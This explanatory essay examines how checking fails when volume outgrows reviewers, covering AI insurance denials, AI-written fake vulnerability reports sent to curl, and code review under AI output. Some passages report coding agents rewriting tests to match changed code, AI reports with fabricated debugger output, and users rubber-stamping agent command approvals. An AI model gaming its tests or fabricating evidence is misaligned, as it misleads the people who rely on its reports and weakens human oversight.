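A checker needs a reason to look for errors, medical knowledge, the patient's records, the insurer's criteria and enough time. Cigna's medical directors had the training and could have asked for the records, but they worked for the company that gained from wrongful denials. Patients have the strongest reason to look for errors, and they learn of a denial as soon as the letter arrives. But they may not know whether the treatment met the insurer's criteria, and many are sick.

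An opposing lawyer in court has both, which is why the invented citations in *Leiske v. Kidd* came to light in five days. The closest equivalent in health insurance is the doctor who ordered the treatment. The doctor knows the patient, has the records and often won't get paid if the refusal stands. But appeals take the doctor's staff time, and the payment for a cheap test may not cover that time.

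AI tools that draft appeal letters can help patients appeal. If such a tool had cut the work from six hours to one, van Terheyden's appeal would have cost $30 of his time and been worth making if his chance of winning was above 9%. Letters alone would have changed Cigna's calculation only if more than half of the patients with wrong refusals had sent one. An insurer that receives many more appeals may also start to process them in bulk.

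### Rules about who decides

State laws mostly try to make the insurer's own doctor review claims. California requires a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims. Maryland requires reviewing doctors to be objective and flexible, and its insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamps the software's output would struggle to comply. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* lists Washington, Texas and Arizona as states where insurers may not rely on AI alone to refuse a claim on medical grounds.

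A ban on denials made by AI alone would not have stopped PxDx, because a doctor signed every denial. To enforce a rule that doctors must use real judgment, regulators need evidence of how each decision was made, such as whether the doctor opened the file and for how long. Cigna's scorecards and timing data are this kind of evidence, but the public learned of them only through a leak.

Since January 2026, federal rules have required most publicly funded plans to answer urgent requests for prior authorization within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days, and to publish figures on their decisions. Private insurers have also promised to require prior authorization for fewer services, according to Undark (2026). The deadlines help patients waiting for an answer, but they give reviewers no additional reason to catch wrong refusals.

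### Paying contractors a share of what they refuse

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-state trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorization. In the trial states, private contractors use AI to review prior authorization requests for selected services, including steroid injections for back pain and nerve stimulators. A provider can skip the request and submit a claim after treatment, but the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. A human clinician must review every refusal.

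GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of reviewing claims but pays WISeR contractors a share of the spending they prevent. That share can reach 20%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for the program's records. A contractor could therefore earn up to $200 for refusing a $1,000 procedure and nothing for approving it.

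CMS doesn't pay a contractor for a refusal that the patient overturns on appeal. National Law Review reports that the contractor also goes unpaid if the provider resubmits the request and wins approval within 120 days. But the contractor earns nothing for approving a request either, so it risks little by refusing first. CMS also adjusts each payment for accuracy and timeliness, but EFF found that low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. A contractor could make up a 10% cut by refusing about 11% more requests.

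The records EFF obtained show that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes letters in which CMS challenged four of the six contractors over backlogs, missing decision letters and patterns of refusals. The contractors that replied mostly blamed the rushed start. A survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks.

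Results from Texas suggest that review by clinicians can still change decisions. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62% of requests there are approved on first submission and 84% after review by a physician at the contractor, Cohere Health. If the figures describe the same requests, physicians approved more than half of those that did not pass at first, although each approval cost their employer a possible payment. That contradicts the simple prediction that reviewers will always side with whoever pays them. The figures don't show how many of the remaining refusals were wrong.

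### Faster approvals and less wasteful care

Insurers argue that automation speeds up approvals and stops care that patients don't need. Fee-for-service medicine pays doctors for each service, which rewards them for ordering more. Yaver (2026) acknowledges this problem in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, even though the piece is highly critical of WISeR. Muney argued that everyone benefits when insurers refuse unneeded care because costs fall.

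There is now evidence that prior authorization reduces use of care. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett's study of WISeR's first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell 7% in the trial states and rose 14% elsewhere. Other targeted services fell 22% in the trial states and 4% elsewhere. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out barely changed, so the program probably caused the drop. The effect weakened in the second quarter. The researchers also could not tell whether the procedures that patients went without were wasteful, and a contractor that refused requests at random would reduce use too.

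Speed is a better reason to automate approvals than refusals. An insurer that wrongly approves a claim pays for its own mistake, so it has a reason to check its software and the means to do so. It could let the software approve claims instantly and have doctors open the file before refusing any. Cigna chose not to do this with PxDx because, as Muney said, reviewing each refusal by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

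## Vulnerability reports sent to the curl project

An insurer's doctors have little reason to catch a wrong refusal. By contrast, the developers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, care a lot about judging every security report correctly, though most of the people they protect pay them nothing. This is hard because anyone can send them a report, and writing one with AI takes almost no effort.

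Daniel Stenberg founded curl almost thirty years ago and still leads it. In *The pressure* (2026), he writes that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. The project is open source, so anyone may read the code and propose changes, and no company owns it. Stenberg can work on it full time because some companies buy support contracts. In 2025 the security team had seven members, and he wrote that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl.

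A *vulnerability* is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. When the curl team confirms one, it rates the severity as low, medium, high or critical, fixes the bug, and publishes an advisory with a number from CVE, the international catalog of known security flaws. If the team wrongly dismisses a report, curl's users remain exposed, and the mistake may go unnoticed until another researcher or an attacker finds the same flaw.

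### What the bounty bought

From 2019 curl ran a *bug bounty*, which paid outsiders from $500 for a minor vulnerability to $10,000 for a critical one. They searched the code at their own expense and were paid only if the team confirmed what they sent. Stenberg's *Tag Archives*, which collects his posts on the bounty, gives the final count as 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and just over $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 per vulnerability.

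The bounty did not pay for checking the reports. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimates that each report takes three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. When about 15% of reports were genuine, the team spent 10 to 80 person-hours for each real vulnerability. By July 2025 only 5% were genuine, which raised the figure to between 30 and 240 person-hours.

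### False reports that cost their senders nothing

In May 2025 someone reported an attack on HTTP/3, a recent protocol for web traffic. The report included a demonstration of the attack and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. Brockmeier (2026) writes in *Open source security in spite of AI* that the supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl and that the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

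Developers call such material "AI slop." Stenberg judged that about 20% of the reports in the first half of 2025 were slop, and he suspected AI in many others. In early 2026 he said at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, that only one report in 20 or 30 was now real, down from one in six. According to his weekly email of December 20, 2025, the project received twelve reports in one week that month, with no confirmed flaws. The following week someone sent a report 736 lines long.

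Stenberg tried to discourage these reports without closing the program. He added a question to the submission form about whether the sender had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also shamed them in public, which helped a little.

None of these measures changed the sender's financial incentive. Suppose an AI-written guess takes ten minutes and has one chance in 100 of earning the average reward. It is worth $11.50, or $69 for an hour of guessing. A skilled researcher who spends 40 hours on a search with an even chance of success earns an average of $575, or about $14 an hour. The bounty would pay the guesser nearly five times as much per hour, while the team spent at least 150 person-hours on every hundred guesses. Before AI, a convincing false report took hours to write, which limited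 how many anyone would send. A smaller reward would have cut the researcher's earnings in the same proportion, so guessing would still have paid better.

The curl project stopped paying bug bounties on February 1, 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith."

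Money was probably not the only cause. Brockmeier reports that someone at Stenberg's FOSDEM talk worked on a project that had never offered a bounty but had still seen such reports rise by 600%. Stenberg also thought many senders sincerely believed they were helping. He saw little change in early February, but by the end of the month he reported in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the inflow had "dried out substantially." The end of the rewards may not explain the drop, because on the same day the project also moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, to GitHub, which hosts its code, and either change could be the cause.

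### Better reports, more work

In March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and received mostly good reports. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, found that the share of reports that were confirmed had recovered to 15–16%, while reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost every sender now used AI. The figures below are all approximate and come from his posts, talks and emails.

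| Period | New reports per week | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | 2 | 5% |
| Late 2025 | 3–12 | 3–5% |
| April 2026 | 8 | 15–16% |

The April figure is an average of one report every 20 hours, but some reports came in bursts. On one Thursday in May, the team received 18 within 24 hours, as many as in two months of 2024, according to the weekly email of May 18, 2026. Over several days in October, the team received about ten a day.

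The time needed to find each real vulnerability should have fallen when the share of reports confirmed tripled, but the total time spent checking rose. At six person-hours per report, about the middle of Stenberg's range, two reports a week take 12 person-hours and eight take 48, and Stenberg was already working 50 hours a week.

Six hours may also be too low for the newer reports. In slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that higher-quality reports take longer. A developer can refute a report about a nonexistent function by searching the code. If the function exists and misbehaves as described, the team has to work out whether an attacker could trigger the misbehavior and what harm would follow.

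Most reports that describe a real fault fail at this second step. About 43% of those sent earlier in 2026 described an ordinary bug that was not a security problem. Including the confirmed vulnerabilities, roughly three in five reports described a real fault, but nearly three-quarters of those faults were not vulnerabilities. Stenberg considers AI great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context, though he says human reporters have the same trouble.

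Several people often run similar tools on the same code, so the team also receives polished duplicate reports. These take time to review, but they may offer some protection, because if the team wrongly dismisses a flaw that one AI tool can find, someone else is likely to report it again.

After confirming a flaw, the team still has to find out when the bug first appeared, write the advisory and agree on its wording with the person who reported it. On October 14 curl published 24 vulnerabilities at once, after a release cycle of six weeks instead of the usual eight. Stenberg also prepared 55 patches for three older versions that the project still supports, according to his email of October 16, 2026.

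Stenberg's slides quote an estimate by Contrast Security, a security company, of what it costs to scan a large business application with AI and review the results. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Just reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time. Each finding cost 9 cents to generate and would cost $36 to check. The estimate assumes every finding gets the full half hour, and a company could save money by grouping similar ones. But even at three minutes each, review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

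### Why the team cannot ignore the queue

People often tell Stenberg to ignore reports written with AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he answers that these reports are now typically accurate, and that a vulnerability is just as dangerous when AI finds it. Attackers can run the same tools. The project has no legal duty to fix vulnerabilities, but its reputation depends on fixing them. Stenberg and a few colleagues also sell support that includes secure releases.

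Skipping a report is also risky because it might describe a serious flaw. In September 2026 Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic reported a bug in how curl uploads files over HTTP/2. In rare circumstances, a malicious server could use it to run its own code on the victim's machine. According to Stenberg's *Category Archives*, a collection of his security posts, the team confirmed the bug within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. It was the first flaw the team had rated high severity since October 2023. Most of the hundreds of other reports that year described minor problems or none, but the team had to read them to find that out.

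The team cannot simply refuse to deal with minor vulnerabilities either. It assigns its own CVE numbers, but a reporter can appeal to MITRE, which oversees such disputes. One reporter did so in February 2026 over a bug the team had fixed in December 2025. The bug affected only web addresses beginning with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. MITRE asked the project for its reasons three times before deciding in curl's favor in late June.

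### A month without reports

In July 2026 the curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports, except from customers with support contracts. Stenberg announced the pause in *curl summer of bliss* (2026), telling anyone with an emergency to buy a contract or wait until August.

The curl team responded to having too much to check as the theory predicts for reviewers with a lot at stake. It shut the queue, so users could see that no review was taking place. Nobody on the team started approving or rejecting reports unread, as Cigna's doctors did with claims.

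The maintainers felt better within days and returned to work they had neglected. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg says no emergency arose, though he could not yet rule out that attackers had benefited. No company bought a contract because of the pause. He took this to mean that commercial users were not worried, but they may also have expected the team to fix any serious problem for free.

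He had feared that a month's worth of reports would arrive in August, but only seven came in the first week, and one described a real, minor vulnerability, according to the email of August 8, 2026. Other security teams he belongs to took no break, and their reports had not really slowed down. The pause may therefore have deterred people who would otherwise have sent reports to curl, but the effect did not last. Several other open-source projects followed curl's example and took time off that summer.

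### Checking in public

Since October 26, after that month's surge, the team has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub and to use HackerOne only for high- and critical-severity ones. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity.

In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg acknowledges that handling minor vulnerabilities publicly does not reduce the work each report requires, but he hopes to increase review capacity by sharing that work among more people. Outsiders can comment on whether a report describes a real vulnerability, write the fix, or look for similar mistakes in nearby code. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), he also invites readers to object if the team labels a report harmless, and promises to reconsider if they make a convincing case.

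The disadvantage is that attackers can read about a flaw before users have the fix, which may take several weeks to reach them. Stenberg accepts this only for minor flaws. Critics worried that someone might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it, but Stenberg replied that researchers almost never understate their findings.

The early results are encouraging, though they cover only a few weeks. In one week of November the team received eight new reports and confirmed none, and it could turn a rejected report into an ordinary bug report with almost no effort. In an email of November 21, 2026, Stenberg also wrote that more than 200 people had contributed code during the year, a record, and that the longer public list gave newcomers more to work on. Sharing the work has therefore moved some of it to code review, and Stenberg spends more of his own time reviewing their proposed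 changes.

The project had already limited the other queue. In October it reduced the number of pull requests a contributor may have open at once to two because, according to its email of October 24, 2026, many people were submitting long AI-written explanations of changes they did not seem to understand. Contributors must now wait until the project has dealt with one of their two open changes before sending another, which limits how much review work one person can create at a time. The rule applies whether or not the contributor used AI, so false answers can't defeat it as they did the earlier disclosure form. It doesn't limit the number of contributors, and a hundred newcomers could still have 200 changes open. It is also easier to impose on strangers than on colleagues, whose employer may want more changes.

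### Forty-five findings in one email

On November 5, Anthropic sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The project had signed up for OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source programs for security flaws. Every finding came with a *reproducer*, a script or program that triggers the fault, and many came with a patch to fix it.

| The team's verdict | Findings |
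|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 identified a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so this share is not directly comparable with the 15–16% of the spring. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the team upheld only one.

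The reproducers probably saved time, because they let a developer see a fault happen instead of having to work out from the text whether it could. The team can also turn the reproducers into tests for the fix. It reached a first verdict on all 45 findings within about two weeks, although Stenberg had spread them over several days to spare his colleagues. But a reproducer doesn't show whether a fault endangers anyone, and most of the claims failed on that question. Many of the faults arose only from combinations of settings that no real user is likely to choose.

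The patches helped less. A few were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to study an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on November 18. The completely wrong finding had the facts backward, and a maintainer who trusted its patch because the other findings were good would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Anthropic sent another 25 findings in early December, all of low severity. The team postponed them until after its next release. Stenberg has said that the team may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial.

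### Making the sender pay

Charging for reports would stop people from sending hundreds of them. One reader of Brockmeier's article proposed a $10 fee, with a $20 payment for every report the project accepts. A sender would then make money on average only if the report had a better than even chance of being accepted. At the 2026 confirmation rate, senders would lose an average of about $7 per report, and many of those who lost money would have found genuine bugs. People who report flaws as a favor would have good reason to stop.

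Combining a refundable deposit with the old bounty would better separate valid reports from bad ones. With a minimum reward of $500, a $10 deposit would make reports with less than about a 2% chance of success lose money on average. Deterring guesses with a 5% chance would take a deposit of about $26. Neither amount would pay for an hour and a half of an expert's time to check reports, but the deposit only has to discourage bad ones.

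Stenberg agrees that a refundable fee would slow people down, but he thinks it is hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system to collect it. The fee would also create a conflict of interest if the team kept the money from reports it rejected. Medicare contractors who earn a share of what they refuse face a similar conflict. The rules would also have to cover the many senders who find a real bug and wrongly call it a vulnerability.

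A reputation system requires nothing extra from honest reporters. HackerOne lowers a user's score when a project rejects a report, but that only matters to people who plan to keep the account. Stenberg would like to require accounts of a minimum age, limit how often people can submit, and use what other projects know about them. But most of curl's reports come from people who have never sent it one before, so a strict filter would turn away many good reporters along with the bad ones. Reputation works better with companies such as Anthropic, which cannot easily return under a new name.

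Requiring a reproducer seems the most useful of these measures. Stenberg argues that a sender who leaves it out just pushes the work of making one onto the team. A reproducer used to be the hardest part of a report, so including one showed that the sender was serious. Now that it takes "just a prompt or two," it no longer shows much about the sender, but it is still good evidence about the fault because a developer can run it. The sender of the fake HTTP/3 report could invent a debugger's output, but could not have made a nonexistent function fail on someone else's computer. Tong's report on the upload bug included a complete reproducible setup, which probably helped the team confirm it so quickly.

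People who report a fault also need to help judge whether it matters. Stenberg asks them to open with a short paragraph of their own that explains the problem and the harm it could do, because he thinks anyone who can't write one hasn't understood the flaw. AI can write that paragraph too, so the project has to rely partly on reporters' goodwill.

In September the security company Aisle showed how much this judgment matters when it sent curl 160 problems its AI tools had found, many with patches, and labeled them as *not* vulnerabilities. That was more than three times as many findings as Anthropic sent in November. But because nobody had claimed that users were in danger, the team could choose which ones to fix, in any order and with no deadline, as Stenberg wrote in his email of September 25, 2026. By then Joshua Rogers, an Aisle employee, had written enough changes himself to become that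 year's fourth most frequent contributor to curl's code.

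## A company that ordered twice as many code changes

The curl project could close its queue to strangers for a month, but a software company can hardly turn away the engineers it pays to change its code. Many companies now press their engineers to use AI to change more of the code.

An engineer who finishes a change usually opens a pull request, and a colleague reads the change before it becomes part of the product. By then, automated tests have normally checked that the program still does what they specify, and tools called linters have checked for bad style and common mistakes. The colleague looks for problems that nobody wrote a test for, such as a case the author forgot, a security hole, or a design that will be hard to change later. Reading the change also teaches the colleague how that part of the program works, which helps when it breaks and the author is away.

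Osmani points out in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that teams usually discard an AI agent's reasons for a change once the code exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct them. Tests also give less protection when the agent can edit them, because it may change what the program does and then rewrite the test to match.

### The order and the result

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software asked its engineers by email to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. It did not limit spending on AI tools, so other firms would probably see smaller gains.

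Output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after their first use of an AI tool. They then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If one developer's output rose by 50% while those colleagues' rose by 20%, the estimated effect of AI would be 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, a gain of 25%.

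On this measure, a developer's output jumped about 12% when they started using AI and had reached 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026, with heavy users gaining most. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once. Better models may have caused some of it, so AI's full effect could have been to multiply output by anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.09. Developers also chose when to start using AI, which could bias the estimates, and two stricter methods gave smaller effects that were not clearly different from zero.

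The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split one change into several. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance.

By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or about $19 per pull request, not counting the engineer's time. If a colleague whose time costs $100 an hour takes 20 minutes to review a pull request, the review costs $33. The costs of producing and checking are much closer here than for a vulnerability report or an AI-written paper.

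### Fewer comments, more machines

From early 2025, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
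| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares don't show how much the volume grew. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. Colleagues commented on 39 of the first 100 and about 65 of the 310, an increase of two-thirds. The number merged without a colleague's review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

An approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a careful reader may find nothing to say. Before the order, too, about half of all changes received only a silent approval. After it, reviewers received twice as many changes, and the changes were larger. The typical reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, but commented reviews stayed at about three a month.

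Changes labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew 9% more human comments but needed no more rounds of revision, which He and colleagues interpret as a sign that work was piling up in front of reviewers. Before volume rose, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass human review, and late in the study it began to approve some automatically.

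The company may not have run out of hours for review. If all developers reviewed as many pull requests as they wrote, at 20 minutes each, each developer's reviewing time would have risen from 7 hours a month to 15. A few people did far more reviewing than the rest and may well have been overloaded, but the company could have spread the work more widely or set a target for it. Its target counted merged changes, which encouraged engineers to write more code but not to read their colleagues' code more carefully.

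### What reverts leave out

A *revert* is a pull request that undoes an earlier one. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. That share should have risen if reviewers were letting many more serious errors through. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer opened 1.4 times as many reverts as before adopting AI and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

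They did not trace each revert to the change it undid, so the figures don't show whether AI-written changes were undone more often than others. Changes labeled as AI-written were less likely to be reverts themselves, but this shows only that AI wrote a smaller share of reverts than of other changes.

Reverts are a good measure of errors that someone notices quickly, can trace to one change, and can undo without losing later work. Engineers repair other errors with a new change. AI makes such repairs easier, so reverts could become rarer even while errors increase. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, the largest increase for any kind of change. Some of these fixes presumably repaired faults that were years old, but the researchers could not tell old faults from new ones because they had no access to the company's bug reports.

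They checked whether authors had to clean up after AI-written changes. In the week after merging an AI-written change, an author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. This suggests people who use AI are busier, with little sign that they spend a larger share of their time on repairs.

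A crash on launch gets noticed within minutes, but a security hole can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and code that nobody understands causes trouble when someone next has to change it. AI's share of the company's pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025 and reached about 90% only at the end of the study, so most of the AI-written code had been in use for less than six months. The researchers had no records of outages or other incidents, and they conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. In earlier research they cite, open-source projects that adopted the AI tool Cursor ended up with more complex code, but developers in a controlled experiment had no more difficulty building on code written with AI help than on code written without it.

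### Seventeen times the code, 30% more releases

More merged changes don't necessarily give users more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, combining public records with Microsoft's data on who used which tools. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of adoption many apparent non-users were using AI privately.

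They added up the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Together, these tools multiplied the number of lines changed by 17.3. They multiplied commits, the bundles of related changes that developers save, by 2.8, pull requests by 2.5, and projects worked on by 1.5. Releases, the packaged versions that people can install, increased by a factor of only 1.3.

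AI writes wordy code, which inflates the number of lines. Releases may understate the gain, because one release can contain any number of changes. But app stores show a similar pattern. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, yet new apps as a group received no more ratings in their first three months than before.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that follows writing the code, such as reviewing it, combining changes and deciding what to ship. How much this holds back output depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25, so if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to code, a firm would raise its ratio of code to human effort by only about 2.5%.

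In their model, when the work arriving at a stage grows by a factor *A* and human effort there stays fixed, output grows by

**[0.75 × A^ρ + 0.25]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

and σ is the elasticity. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. Doubling the code then gives 0.75 × ⅛ + 0.25 = 0.344, and raising that to the power −⅓ gives 1.43. The table shows the result for other elasticities.

| Elasticity | Output with twice the code | With ten times the code | With unlimited code |
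|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 (the estimate) | 1.43 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 5.62 | no limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.75 | 7.75 | no limit |

At 0.25, extra code can raise a stage's output by at most 59% unless people also put in more effort. The gain shrinks at each stage, so a doubling becomes a 43% increase after one stage and a 25% increase after the next.

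The estimate covers all the human effort at each stage, not just review, and the economists fitted it to the autocomplete tools of 2022, which help only with writing code. Newer agents raised commits and pull requests by more than the model predicted, presumably because they also help with later stages. The customer-support company also used AI to review changes. Its merge rate fell only from 91% to 85% while its volume tripled, so review did not limit its output the way the model would suggest if people were still doing all the checking.

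### Figures from companies that sell review tools

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports much worse results from data on 22,000 developers. According to Osmani, Faros found that as teams moved from low to high AI use, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, median review time by 441.5%, and pull requests merged without review by 31.3%.

This is weaker evidence than the study of the customer-support company, though both rely on automatically recorded activity. Osmani himself warns that Faros gains customers when managers worry about AI-written code. Teams that take up AI heavily may also be growing or starting new products, and the figures as he reports them don't separate those changes from the effect of AI. Percentage increases are also hard to interpret without a starting point. A 31.3% increase in unreviewed changes could mean a rise from 3 in 100 to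 4 in 100, or from 30 to 39. Still, Faros counted incidents, which He and colleagues could not, and an increase in incidents even a tenth as large would matter.

Osmani puts the most weight on figures from GitClear, another analytics company. Daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users but were only about 12% more productive than they had been a year earlier. He calls the gap between the two numbers "the review problem stated in one line." But only the second number compares the same people over time. Developers who already wrote a lot of code may have been more likely to adopt AI, which could explain some of the fourfold difference, and GitClear acknowledges such selection even in the 12%.

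### Approving 97% of requests

A coding agent can delete files or send data elsewhere, so for a long time Claude Code asked users to approve each such action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

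The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The company was also studying its own product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default in August 2026. Even so, the stakes were the same throughout, so the drop from 17% to 5% suggests that repeated requests reduce attention.

Users behaved differently when Claude Code showed them a plan before starting work, and rejected 39% of the plans. Plans come up less often than command requests, and users have opinions about them. Some users had probably changed their minds about what they wanted, so 39% isn't the rate at which they caught errors. But it does show that people who click through command requests will read something that requires a real decision. Pull requests fall between the two, because a reviewer sees fewer of them than an agent's user sees command requests, but may have no opinion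 about a colleague's change.

### How AI companies review their own code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Before Anthropic introduced an AI reviewer, only 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments, according to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), and customers reported skimming many of theirs. The AI reviewer takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 per pull request, roughly the cost of 10 to 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. After its introduction, the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose to 54%. A person still has to approve each change, but many of those comments presumably come from the AI, so the increase doesn't show that people read more.

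Anthropic also ran its AI reviewer on past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Any human review of those changes had missed the bugs, but the comparison leaves out bugs that people caught before they caused an incident.

One OpenAI team has made human review optional, and AI agents do nearly all the reviewing. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, built an internal product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. The team merged about 1,500 pull requests, averaging almost 700 lines each. That was 3.5 pull requests a day per engineer, which would take each engineer nearly six hours a day to read at 400 lines an hour.

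Lopopolo justifies this by saying that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive," and adds that the same approach would be irresponsible for a team that produced less code. But the engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, until they wrote rules that agents could enforce. They don't yet know whether such a program will stay coherent over years. Their product has only hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, so a bad change does limited harm. Payment errors corrected afterward would cost a bank much more.

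### Did colleagues keep each other honest?

At the customer-support company, most of the checking moved to machines. The automatic approvals were not a review failure, because the company had chosen to drop the requirement for a human check on those changes. Silent approvals, which roughly tripled, are more worrying because the record shows a human review whether or not the reviewer read the code.

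Some of the lost human review may have been unnecessary. Suppose a $33 human review finds half of the errors left after the tests and AI review, and each missed error costs the company $5,000. The human review pays for itself if more than 1.3% of changes reach the reviewer with an error. Nobody has published that error rate for this company, and a steady revert rate can't establish that it is below 1.3%.

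The reviewer may have less to gain from checking than the company does. When a product breaks, customers suffer first and the company may lose their business. Colleagues share the repair work, so the person who approved the change may bear only a small part of the loss. If that part is worth $250, perhaps an evening's work, the reviewer personally gains from checking only when more than 26% of changes contain an error. The reviewer also has a colleague waiting who wants approval today. The curl maintainers, by contrast, answer publicly for every flaw.

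AI-written code changes were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they drew slightly more comments. Responsibility to other people may be part of the reason. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who lets the automated check approve everything when he writes his own code, but checks each item himself when he has Claude Code review a colleague's pull request. This is one person's habit, reported by the company that sells the tool, but it fits the idea that people check more carefully when a colleague will see the mistake.

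## Journals and conferences with more papers than reviewers

Companies pay software engineers to read each other's code, but scientists usually check papers for journals and conferences without pay, often for editors they have never met. In *peer review*, an editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, called referees or reviewers, who point out its faults and recommend whether to publish it. The authors normally don't learn who the reviewers are.

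A reviewer therefore has little personal stake in catching a mistake. Missed mistakes harm the people who rely on the paper. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, recalls that in 2020 the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of a major trial because of a paper whose data nobody could verify. The paper was later retracted. The problem surfaced quickly because so many people were studying the drug. An error in a paper that few people use may be found only years later, or never.

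### Four depths of checking

| Check | Rough time | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| An editor's glance | 10 minutes | Papers that are off topic or plainly weak |
| A referee's reading | 3 hours | Gaps in the argument, missing comparisons |
| A rerun of the analysis on the original data | 1–3 days | Programming errors, results that the stated method doesn't produce |
| A replication with new data | Hundreds of hours | Flukes and invented data |

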